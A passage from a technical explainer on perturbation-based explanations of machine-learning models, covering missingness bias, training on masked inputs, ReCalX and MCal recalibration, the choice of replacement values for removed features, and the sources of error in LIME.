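Here pₖ is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share of altered inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if the two are identical. If a model labels half of the clean scans and 90 percent of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

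The measure needs no true labels, but it can miss errors. If masking flips as many tumour scans to "healthy" as healthy scans to "tumor", the class frequencies stay the same and the bias is zero. The bias can also be high for a model that handles missing information perfectly. Suppose a model correctly finds tumours in 60 percent of scans, and someone then blacks out every scan completely. The best remaining answer is a 60 percent probability of a tumour, so the model predicts "tumor" every time and the bias is ln(1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.51. A high value is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when only a few patches are missing.

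### Is the output on an odd input still the model's behaviour?

One could argue that nothing has gone wrong, because a model's output on a strange input is still its output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) concede this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a single trained model, they argue, the score unambiguously fell because replacing the features changed the prediction. The score might have fallen less if the training data had included masked inputs, but that would have produced a different model.

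Hase and colleagues' own objection is about what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to find out how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. Training data determine much of a model's behaviour on similar inputs. On very different inputs, where the model had no data to learn from, its outputs depend much more on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the designer's choice of architecture and settings. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

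Their example uses BERT, a language model originally trained to fill in words hidden behind a placeholder, the mask token. Suppose someone trains BERT further to rate single words as positive or negative, then explains each rating by replacing the word with the mask token. A word's importance is its score minus the mask token's score. But the mask token never occurs in the sentiment data, so those data don't determine its score. If "good" scores 0.9 and the mask token happens to score 0.5, the importance of "good" is 0.4. If a different random seed had led to a mask-token score of 0.95, the importance would be −0.05, and "good" would appear to be slight evidence against a positive rating.

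This argument relies on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues don't test on users. The claim also won't hold for every purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a classifier performs on damaged photos is interested in the behaviour that Hase and colleagues want to exclude.

Random seeds also affect explanations that don't use unusual inputs. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compares networks that differ only in their random seed or in one training example, and finds that their saliency maps differ. A theorem in the paper suggests that models of similar quality can have arbitrarily different gradients. The seed should still be a bigger problem for outputs on masked inputs, because training pushes networks with different seeds towards the same outputs on ordinary inputs but does much less to align their outputs on other inputs.

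Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone can also exploit this freedom to build a model that looks harmless under such probes while relying on attributes such as race or gender.

### Training on masked inputs

The direct remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well as full ones. Hase and colleagues do this with **counterfactual training**. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. To do well on these copies, the model has to estimate how likely each label is given only the remaining words. Its output on a masked text then comes close to the best guess without the missing words, which is what removal is supposed to measure.

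Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. To measure the benefit, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models with different random seeds on a standard dataset of sentence pairs and deleted 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random. Counterfactual training improved accuracy on these masked texts by up to 22.9 points. This shows that the masked texts had become much more familiar to the models, but it is only indirect evidence about the seed's influence on explanations, which Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee the method removes.

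Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined the fine-tuning method for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100 percent. As a check, they also masked every token, leaving the length of the text as the only clue. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, even though their original training had included mask tokens. Models fine-tuned on masked texts passed the check, with no loss of accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets. They needed about twice as many passes through the training data, and training was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets.

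However, explanations don't use random masks, so training on random masks might not be enough. Madsen and colleagues therefore also masked tokens in the order given by various importance rankings and ran a statistical test on the network's internal activations. The masked texts consistently resembled the training distribution only for models with the new fine-tuning. The exceptions were some datasets with every token masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the test.

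Training with masks also helped the ResNet. After Jain and colleagues retrained it with half of the patches blacked out, more patches could be removed before its predictions changed. But they point out that conclusions about the retrained network may not apply to the original. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to explain a model already in use, though not for a developer who plans to deploy the retrained version.

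Some language models learn a suitable replacement during ordinary training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict masked tokens at every position, so its mask token represents "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time and are the usual choice for chatbots, have no such token, and zero embeddings and padding tokens are also off-distribution for them.

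Models with a built-in way of handling missing values can still show missingness bias. XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees, accepts blank cells in a table. But Sridhar and colleagues found that on two medical datasets, leaving cells blank produced more of this bias than filling them with averages.

### How poor calibration changes a ranking

If retraining is not an option, one can correct the model's outputs instead. In an early proposal, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) multiply each output by a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the altered image resembles the training data, and apply this to RISE, occlusion and LIME. As an example of the problem, they point to a handwritten-digit classifier that assigned 91 percent confidence to an image of pure noise. This weighting reduces the influence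 of an overconfident output, but it doesn't estimate what the output should have been.

More recent repairs try to estimate that using **calibration**, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the inputs to which a calibrated model gives a 70 percent probability of a tumour, 70 percent show one. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) work out how poor calibration on altered inputs affects importance values.

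They start with importance over a whole dataset. Let u(S), the predictive power of a set of features S, be the reduction in the model's average loss when the features in S are restored and all the others stay replaced. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Two standard facts lead to the result:

- With S intact, the average loss equals H − information(S) + error(S). H is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything about the input, information(S) is how much the model's outputs reveal about the label, and error(S) is their calibration error.
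- With every feature at a fixed replacement value, the model gives the same output for all inputs. Its average loss equals H plus the KL divergence between the true label frequencies and that output, which we can call the baseline bias.

Subtracting the first loss from the second cancels H:

u(S) = baseline bias + information(S) − error(S)

The baseline bias is the same for every set S, so it can't affect the order of two features, but the calibration error can. Suppose that with only feature A intact, the outputs carry 0.50 units of information about the label and have a calibration error of 0.20. With only feature B intact, they carry 0.45 units and have an error of 0.05. Leaving out the shared baseline bias, predictive power is the information minus the calibration error, which is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B. B therefore ranks above A, even though the outputs based on A carry more information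 about the label.

The concession by Hase and colleagues applies here too. The 0.30 accurately measures how much this model's loss falls when A alone is restored. It misleads only readers who want to know how much information the model extracts from A. Both quantities also refer to the true labels, so they measure what helps the model to be right, which may differ from what drives its predictions, including the wrong ones.

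For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues offer a bound. Let φ be the actual explanation, φ* the explanation that a perfectly calibrated model would give, and E the largest calibration error over all sets S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × Σ over i of (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2E + √( 8 ln(1/δ) )

At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is about 4.9. But Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so no two can differ by more than 2, and the left-hand side cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore holds for any two sets of Shapley values, however different, even if the calibration error is zero. Lowering the confidence doesn't make the bound informative, because reducing the second term to 0.01 would require a confidence of about 0.001 percent.

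A useful guarantee would need to bound the error in every output that goes into a Shapley value. If each output is within ε of its ideal value, the Shapley value is within 2ε of its own ideal, so two features whose Shapley values differ by more than 4ε are in the right order. A small calibration error doesn't provide such a bound for any single input, because calibration is a property of groups of inputs. The case for calibration in single explanations therefore rests on experiments.

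### ReCalX and MCal

ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, adapts a common technique called temperature scaling. A classifier turns its logits zₖ into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides them all by a number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ over j of exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. People usually choose a single T that works well on intact inputs. ReCalX instead groups altered inputs by the fraction of features missing, typically into ten bins, and uses true labels to fit a separate T for each bin. For each bin, Decker and colleagues used ten altered versions of each of 200 validation examples.

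On ImageNet with black replacement, the worst calibration error of a ResNet-50 fell from 0.418 to 0.013. For a vision transformer, ordinary temperature scaling increased the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008. Reductions on tabular data varied more, from 7 to 92 percent.

The explanations changed as well. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three highest-ranked features and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33 percent with the corrected ranking and 24 percent with the original one. This suggests that the corrected ranking better identifies features useful for the task, though a retrained model may use features differently from the original. ReCalX also made explanations of image classifiers more stable under tiny changes to the image, but this is weaker evidence because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly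 stable and uninformative.

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, applies a more flexible correction to the logits:

corrected z = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. For a brain-scan model with four classes, that makes 20 numbers to fit. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original model's prediction on the intact input, which means that MCal needs no true labels. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimisation finds the best solution, and fitting took five seconds or less in their timed runs. As with ReCalX, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

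Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. On one of the three image datasets, missingness bias fell from 0.17 to 0.009. MCal often did better than retraining, but retraining did best on the brain scans. Using a single MCal correction for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining. After the correction, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for the brain scans were also better at preserving the original prediction on their own. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of a model's outputs, but say it may be harder to correct in other types of model.

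### Is the corrected model still the one to explain?

The main difference between the two methods is that MCal can change the predicted class, while temperature scaling can't. Suppose a model gives a masked scan a logit of 1.0 for "tumor" and 1.5 for "healthy", which makes "healthy" 62 percent likely. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 56 percent, but "healthy" remains the prediction, as it would at any temperature. If MCal adds 1 to the "tumor" logit, "tumor" becomes the prediction at 62 percent.

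Temperature scaling is therefore the more conservative repair, but it also corrects less. ReCalX doesn't change the predicted class, so it couldn't have restored the "tumor" prediction in the brain-scan example. It also can't reduce missingness bias as defined above, which counts only predicted classes. In a two-class model, it can't change the order of the leave-one-out drops either, because it divides the scores of all inputs with one feature missing by the same temperature, which keeps them in the same order. It can change Shapley and LIME rankings because these methods combine outputs from inputs with different numbers of missing features.

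Decker and colleagues require that a correction preserve the information the outputs carry about the label. This requirement alone does little to keep the corrected model faithful to the original, because swapping "tumor" and "healthy" in every output would satisfy it. Temperature scaling prevents such swaps because it never changes the order of the classes for a given input.

MCal has no such protection. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, but they offer reassurance by reporting that accuracy improved at every masking rate, including on unmasked inputs. Accuracy can improve only if some predictions change, so the corrected classifier must sometimes disagree with the original even on intact inputs. Correcting only the masked inputs avoids this disagreement.

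The correction still changes what the scores mean. Sridhar and colleagues fit MCal in a way that makes a corrected output an estimate of what the original model would have predicted for the whole scan, given its logits for the masked one. This is a sensible definition of removal, and arguably closer to what a doctor wants to know than how black squares affect the model's output. But an explanation based on it describes the model together with a statistical correction, and the attributions add up to a difference between corrected scores. Anyone who uses such a method should disclose the correction and, if the corrected and uncorrected rankings disagree, show both.

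A feature ranking can look more plausible after correction and still be wrong. Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, on a medical exam question about a patient with hematuria (blood in the urine). After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria", which is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs in the answer choices. This makes the explanation more plausible to a doctor, but Sridhar and colleagues say it still needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

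## How much does the ranking depend on what replaces a feature?

Retraining and recalibration change how a model responds to altered inputs. Users can also change the alteration itself by replacing a feature with something other than a black patch. A more realistic replacement lowers the risk of a misleading score, but realism isn't the only consideration, because replacements also differ in what they measure. Different replacements can rank different features first for the same model and input.

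### Six ways to remove a feature

| Replacement | What the model receives | What a change in the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Black, zero or the feature's average | The effect of having the original value rather than this one |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The effect of fine detail |
| Marginal draw | A value from the data, whatever the kept features are | The effect of having the original value rather than a typical one, with the rest of the input fixed |
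| Conditional draw | A value that occurs together with the kept features | The effect of learning the original value when one already knows the kept features |
| Generative fill-in | Content that a second model invents to fit the surroundings | Roughly the same as a conditional draw |
| Attention masking | The input without that token's information | The effect of letting the model use the token at all |

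Covert and colleagues express most of these options as formulas for v(S), the score when only the features in S keep their values. Write x_S for the kept values, r for the fixed replacements and X′ for random ones:

fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, r)

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′), where X′ follows the distribution of the missing features in the whole dataset

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′), where X′ follows their distribution among inputs that match x_S

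A marginal draw can copy all the missing values from one other example, which preserves the correlations among them, or copy each value from a different example. In the first case, the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the fixed-value Shapley values computed using each example in the dataset as the baseline.

Blurring removes a feature only partly. It erases the texture of a small object but leaves a mountain recognisable. LIME's default for tables has a subtler version of this problem. It replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the value it is supposed to remove. In a yes/no column, LIME always turns "yes" into "no", so it measures the effect of flipping the answer rather than of not knowing it.

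Attention masking works only in transformers, where each token gathers information from other tokens through attention. Setting a token's entry in the attention mask to zero stops the other tokens from using information from that token. Users have to run the model themselves to do this, so a commercial service that accepts only text and images would not allow it.

### The blind spot of a fixed colour

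Suppose the replacement colour is black and the photo shows a black cat. Painting the cat black changes nothing, so v(S) is the same with and without the cat for every set S. Leave-one-out and Shapley values therefore give the cat zero, however much the network relies on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives the cat zero, because each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − rᵢ, which is zero for the cat's pixels.

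Covert and colleagues found this effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The black pixels in the gap at the top of a 4 carry a lot of information because they distinguish it from a 9. But when the replacement value is zero, black pixels can never receive credit.

Switching to a grey replacement only moves the blind spot to grey objects, since replacing grey with grey changes nothing. Using values drawn from the data avoids this problem wherever the data vary, because most of those values will differ from the original.

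### A feature the model never reads can rank first

Marginal and conditional draws agree if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the two can disagree completely, even for a very simple model:

f = x₁

The data have two features, x₁ and x₂. Both are standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2.

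The two kinds of removal differ only in the score they give when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. Marginal draws of x₁ don't depend on x₂ and average 0, while for standard normal features, conditional draws average 0.9 × x₂, which is 1.8 here.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 0 | 1.8 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.8) = 0.1 |
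| Shapley value of x₂ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.9 |

For this input, conditional removal gives x₂ nine times the credit of x₁, although the model never reads x₂. In general, the conditional values are x₁ − 0.45x₂ for x₁ and 0.45x₂ for x₂. The value for x₂ is larger in absolute size whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.9x₂, which happens for about 36 percent of inputs.

Conditional Shapley values also depend on which columns the table contains. Suppose someone adds x₃, an exact copy of x₂. The model doesn't use x₃ either, but the conditional values become −0.2 for x₁ and 0.6 each for x₂ and x₃. The only feature the model uses now appears to count against the prediction. The marginal values remain 1 for x₁ and 0 for the others.

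Both results are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but Covert and colleagues note that the standard software uses marginal draws by default. For decision trees, the software also offers a method that weights each tree's branches by the share of training examples that followed them. This method only roughly approximates conditional removal, and Covert and colleagues show that it doesn't correspond to any single distribution of the data.

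### True to the model or true to the data?

Hugh Chen and colleagues summed up the resulting dispute over explanations in the title of their 2020 paper, "True to the Model or True to the Data?"

The case for being true to the model is that an explanation of f = x₁ should not credit x₂. Dominik Janzing and colleagues gave this view a causal basis in 2020, as Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) recount in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. Removing a feature is an intervention on the model's input that breaks the link between that feature and the others, so on this view it is wrong to condition the replacement on the kept features. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ exists in the world, but the model doesn't use it to compute f. Marginal removal fits this view because a feature the model doesn't read never changes v and so always gets zero credit.

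Covert and colleagues use the rules of probability to argue the opposite. If a classifier outputs the probability of a label given all the features, the probability given only some of them must be the average of those outputs over the missing values, weighted by how likely those values are given the kept features. They prove that this conditional average is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the true data distribution. Filling in fixed values would be consistent only if the missing features always took those values, and drawing values independently only if the features were unrelated. For a model that predicts as well as possible, conditional removal also measures how much information each feature carries about the label.

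This can be what an auditor wants. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's postcode and x₂ is ethnicity, which the model never reads. Marginal removal correctly shows that deleting the ethnicity column would not change the model's decisions. Conditional removal shows that those decisions still vary with ethnicity, because postcode is correlated with it. Covert and colleagues recommend conditional removal for finding such hidden influences, but they concede that it can make unused features look important and that other approaches may be better for studying the model's mechanism.

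A weakness of marginal removal is that it can force a model to extrapolate into regions where it had no training data. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou showed this in 2021 for permutation importance, which marginally removes one feature at a time by shuffling its column in the dataset and records how much the model's performance drops. If the columns are height and weight, shuffling one of them can produce people who are two metres tall and weigh 40 kilograms. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding in its work on audits.

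A small change to the example can reverse the marginal ranking. Let g equal x₁ if x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 2, and x₁ + 10 otherwise. In the data, a gap of more than 2 occurs about eight times in a million, so ordinary testing would almost never distinguish g from f. But marginal draws often create such gaps. With x₂ fixed at 2, half of the draws for x₁ are below zero and receive the extra 10, so v(x₂) rises from 0 to 5. For the same reason, v(x₁) rises from 1 to 2.6. The marginal Shapley values change from 1 and 0 to −0.7 and 1.7, while the conditional values stay at 0.1 and 0.9.

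As a defender of marginal removal could argue, x₂ deserves some credit because g reads it, but most of the 1.7 describes how g behaves on inputs that practically never occur. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reports that Dylan Slack and colleagues used behaviour on such inputs to build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, and that Christopher Frye and colleagues showed that conditional removal can expose this reliance.

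Conditional removal is also harder to carry out. One can look for examples that match the kept features, but hardly any exist when there are many features or the values are continuous. The alternatives are to assume a convenient distribution, train a generative model, or train a second network to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. The explanation then includes the errors of whichever approximation the user chose.

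I think marginal removal is the better way to determine what a model uses, because it gives zero to features the model doesn't read, which by definition the model doesn't use. Conditional attributions can be nonzero for such features, so they can't establish that a model reads a feature.

A positive marginal value establishes that the model uses the feature, but the size of that value can depend heavily on inputs that never occur. Users should therefore check how unusual the altered inputs are before they trust the ranking.

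### How much the choice changes results

Covert and colleagues tested how much the replacement matters using a model that predicted from 12 census features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarising the results, and used each of the 30 combinations to explain the predictions for 256 people. Replacing features with fixed values, or with values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, gave very different attributions from the other removal methods. Drawing values from the marginal distribution gave attributions fairly close to those from approximations of conditional removal. It made almost no difference whether the missing values were copied from one example or from several, which suggests that the features in this dataset were only weakly dependent or that the model did not pick up the dependence.

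The best available reference for conditional removal was a set of models, one trained on each subset of the 12 features. A second network, trained on partial inputs, came closest to this reference on average but occasionally made large errors.

The choice mattered more on MNIST, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 digits by Shapley values, deleted them from the top of the ranking down, and recorded the network's average loss along the way. A higher loss means that the ranking found pixels the network needed. But the test also has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the winner depended on what that was:

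| How the test removed pixels | Ranking made with zeros | Ranking made with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| New model trained with missing pixels | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Each ranking scored best when the test removed pixels the same way the explanation did. The new model also approximates conditional removal, so it is not a neutral test. It measures how informative the pixels are rather than how the original network used them.

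Leave-one-out worked badly with conditional removal. In the test that used the second network, its ranking scored 0.4, against 3.2 for Shapley values. The neighbours of a single missing pixel largely reveal its value, so conditionally removing it changes almost nothing.

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use Shapley values to measure how far such a model relies on its text input instead of the picture. For each example they combine the values of all the tokens into one score, which is higher if the inputs pull the answer towards what the model would say without the image. They computed this score for 100 yes/no questions with six ways of removing tokens:

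| Removal | Average score | Average score on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | −0.33 | +0.18 |
| Embedding of the padding token | −0.44 | +0.03 |
| Average embedding | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| Black image patches | −0.57 | −0.15 |
| Grey image patches | −0.43 | −0.03 |
| Blurred image patches | −0.36 | +0.14 |

The order of the 100 examples barely changed between methods, and the other five methods' orders had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the order from attention masking. But the largest average score was almost twice the smallest in magnitude, and on wrong answers even the sign of the average depended on the method. Someone using attention masking would conclude that the model's mistakes came from relying on language, while someone using black patches would not. Only a minority of the 100 answers were wrong, so the averages for wrong answers are rough. The comparison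 also ranks examples rather than the tokens within one example, so it doesn't show how stable an ordinary feature ranking would be.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues prefer attention masking because it excludes a token without replacing it with another signal. They used each method to remove the whole image, then compared the model's answers with those it gave to the text alone. The KL divergence between the two was 0.37 with attention masking and between 1.38 and 3.27 with the other methods. Attention masking therefore came closest to reproducing the text-only answers, but did not fully match them.

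No replacement is best for every task. Jumelet and Zuidema trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "([])". It reached perfect accuracy, so it must have learned which brackets belong together. They replaced pairs of brackets in four ways and checked whether the matching pairs received the highest importance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Replacing them with zeros scored 0.68, with marginal draws 0.94 and with conditional draws 0.96. Swapping each bracket for the other type, "(" for "[", scored 1.00, but few tasks have such a convenient replacement.

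The order reversed when Jumelet and Zuidema tested RoBERTa on the grammar of English sentences. Zeros scored 0.70 and the padding token 0.76, while marginal draws scored about 0.5. This result is harder to interpret because they compared the importance of word pairs with a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and nobody knows how closely RoBERTa follows that analysis.

### Small changes to the input or the model

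The choice of replacement also affects how stable an explanation is. Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much attributions can change when the input changes slightly from x to x′. Let L be the most that the score can change per unit of distance in the input, B the largest absolute score, and M the rate at which the conditional distribution of the missing features can change as the kept ones vary. For Shapley values and leave-one-out, the distance between the two lists of attributions is at most

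2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖ for fixed values and marginal draws

2√d × (L + 2BM) × ‖x − x′‖ for conditional draws

The conditional limit is looser because changing a kept feature alters both the input and the replacements. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, M is about 1.5. If B and L are both 1, the factor in the middle is 1 for marginal draws and about 4.1 for conditional draws. At a correlation of 0.99, the conditional factor rises to about 11.

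If the model changes instead, conditional removal has the stronger guarantee. For every kind of removal, the attributions of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between their scores. That largest difference is taken over all conceivable inputs for fixed values or marginal draws, but only over inputs that can occur in the data for conditional draws. This is why adding a rare jump to f = x₁ changed its marginal attributions but hardly affected the conditional ones.

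These limits describe the worst case, and Lin and colleagues call them conservative. In that example, the attributions moved by 2.4, while the limit for marginal draws was 28. A looser limit for conditional explanations therefore doesn't show that they are less stable in practice. In experiments on wine-quality data, penalising large weights during training made Shapley explanations more stable for all three kinds of removal.

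### When equally good models disagree

Correlated features cause a further problem that no replacement can remove. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can have all three of these properties:

- It is *faithful*: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
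- It is *stable*: the ranking is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is *complete*: the ranking decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that add up to the score.

Importance here means a feature's overall importance to a model, measured, for example, by the average size of its SHAP values across a dataset, rather than its importance for one input.

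The theorem assumes that for any two collinear features, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking must put the same one higher for every model. But one of the models gives the other feature more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The assumption is often realistic. If an outcome depends equally on x₁ and x₂, which again have a correlation of 0.9, the models f = x₁ and h = x₂ predict it equally well. With marginal removal, the average size of the Shapley values is 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the first model, and the reverse in the second. With conditional removal, the two values are closer, at 0.50 and 0.36, but the models still rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional removal can't avoid this reversal if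 the two features have equal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in its causal structure. If their effects differ enough, the order can become stable.

In practice, the models can come from the same training procedure with different random seeds. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. The severity depends on the type of model. Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, while a large random forest spreads importance almost evenly. They recommend averaging the importance values over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie if the features remain indistinguishable, which makes the ranking more stable but less complete.

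Under the theorem, an explanation of one particular model can still be correct. Sorting that model's features by importance gives a faithful ranking, and a complete one if no two values are equal. Stability fails only across models. For example, a lender might use a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. The deployed model may rely more on income, and the lender can accurately say so in a refusal notice. But after retraining on the same data, the main reason for refusing the same applicant could become the debt-to-income ratio, so the lender shouldn't present either ranking as a fact about what makes borrowers default.

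## How well does a simple surrogate describe the model near an input?

LIME's weights depend on the surrogate as well as on the replacement value, which determines what each altered input contains. The weights describe the model only as well as the surrogate matches it near the input, and "near" can be defined in very different ways.

### Where LIME's errors come from

Each of LIME's four steps (grouping, sampling, weighting by distance and fitting) adds its own error.

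Grouping limits what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No list of important patches can explain this, because the tone covers every patch. Grouping can also hide small details. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned office documents into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on these scans often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. With features based on text boxes, LIME ranked the code first for 15 of 60 documents. With superpixels, which merged the code with the background around it, the code reached the top five for only 5 of those 15 and ranked about 39th on average in the other ten.

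For tables, LIME's default software splits each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The surrogate's only input from each column is whether the altered value falls in the same bin as the original. Two loan applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. An applicant just across a bin boundary can get a completely different explanation.

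The second error comes from sampling inputs that are far from the original. For images, LIME keeps each patch with a probability of one half, so a typical sample lacks half the picture. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found that the samples were about 70 percent as far from the original photo as an all-black image.

Weighting is supposed to correct for this, but it can leave the surrogate with almost no data to fit. Suppose an image has 20 patches, distance squared is the number of missing patches, and the width σ is 0.25, which Tan and colleagues give as the default for images. A sample with one missing patch has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, and one with ten missing patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two samples in 100,000 keep at least 19 patches. The software also adds a penalty that pulls the surrogate's coefficients towards zero, and with sample weights this small,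 the penalty dominates the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues expected weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but Tan and colleagues found that at small widths LIME was more stable without weighting.

The same width can produce very different weights with another distance measure. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text, and a width of 0.25 then gives a weight of about 0.25 to a text with half its words missing.

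The last error comes from the linear fit, which can't represent curves or interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In the document study, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.57 depending on the grouping, so even the best surrogate failed to reproduce more than 40 percent of the variation.

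### One feature with two signs

A function of one variable shows how much the neighbourhood matters:

f(x) = x³ − 3x, explained at x = 0

Draw samples a from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line to the values f(a). The slope of the best line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a. For this distribution, a² averages s² and a⁴ averages 3s⁴, so

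slope = (3s⁴ − 3s²) / s² = 3s² − 3

| Width s | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −3 | close to 1 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 | 0.46 |

The gradient at x = 0 is −3, which matches the slope fitted in the narrowest neighbourhood. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else, so narrow samples give a negative slope and wide samples a positive one. Every slope in the table is correct for its own neighbourhood. But someone who looked only at the fit with s = 2 would conclude that increasing x raises the score, although a small increase from 0 lowers it. The R² of 0.46 would not seem unusual, since several of the document surrogates fitted no better.

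Rankings can also change with the width s. If we add a second feature, so that the model is x³ − 3x + 2y, and explain it at x = y = 0, the slope for y is 2 at every width. Ranked by absolute slope, x comes first at s = 0.5, y at s = 1, and x again at s = 2, where its slope has the opposite sign from its slope at s = 0.5.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an early mathematical analysis of LIME for tabular data, shows that LIME can also give zero weight to a feature that is important to the prediction if the kernel width is poorly chosen.

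### Why the slope is an average gradient

The derivative of x³ − 3x is 3x² − 3, and its average over the same Gaussian samples is 3s² − 3, exactly the slope of the best line. This holds for almost any smooth function. If p is the density of a Gaussian centred on x, its derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a) / s². Integration by parts then gives

average of f′(a) = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/s²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = cov(a, f(a)) / s²

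The left-hand side requires derivatives, while the right-hand side requires only the model's outputs. Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma.

SmoothGrad, a gradient method that Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's gradients at those copies. C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, fits a linear function to the model's scores for such noisy copies, with no distance weights and no penalty. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods converge to the same explanation for any number of features.

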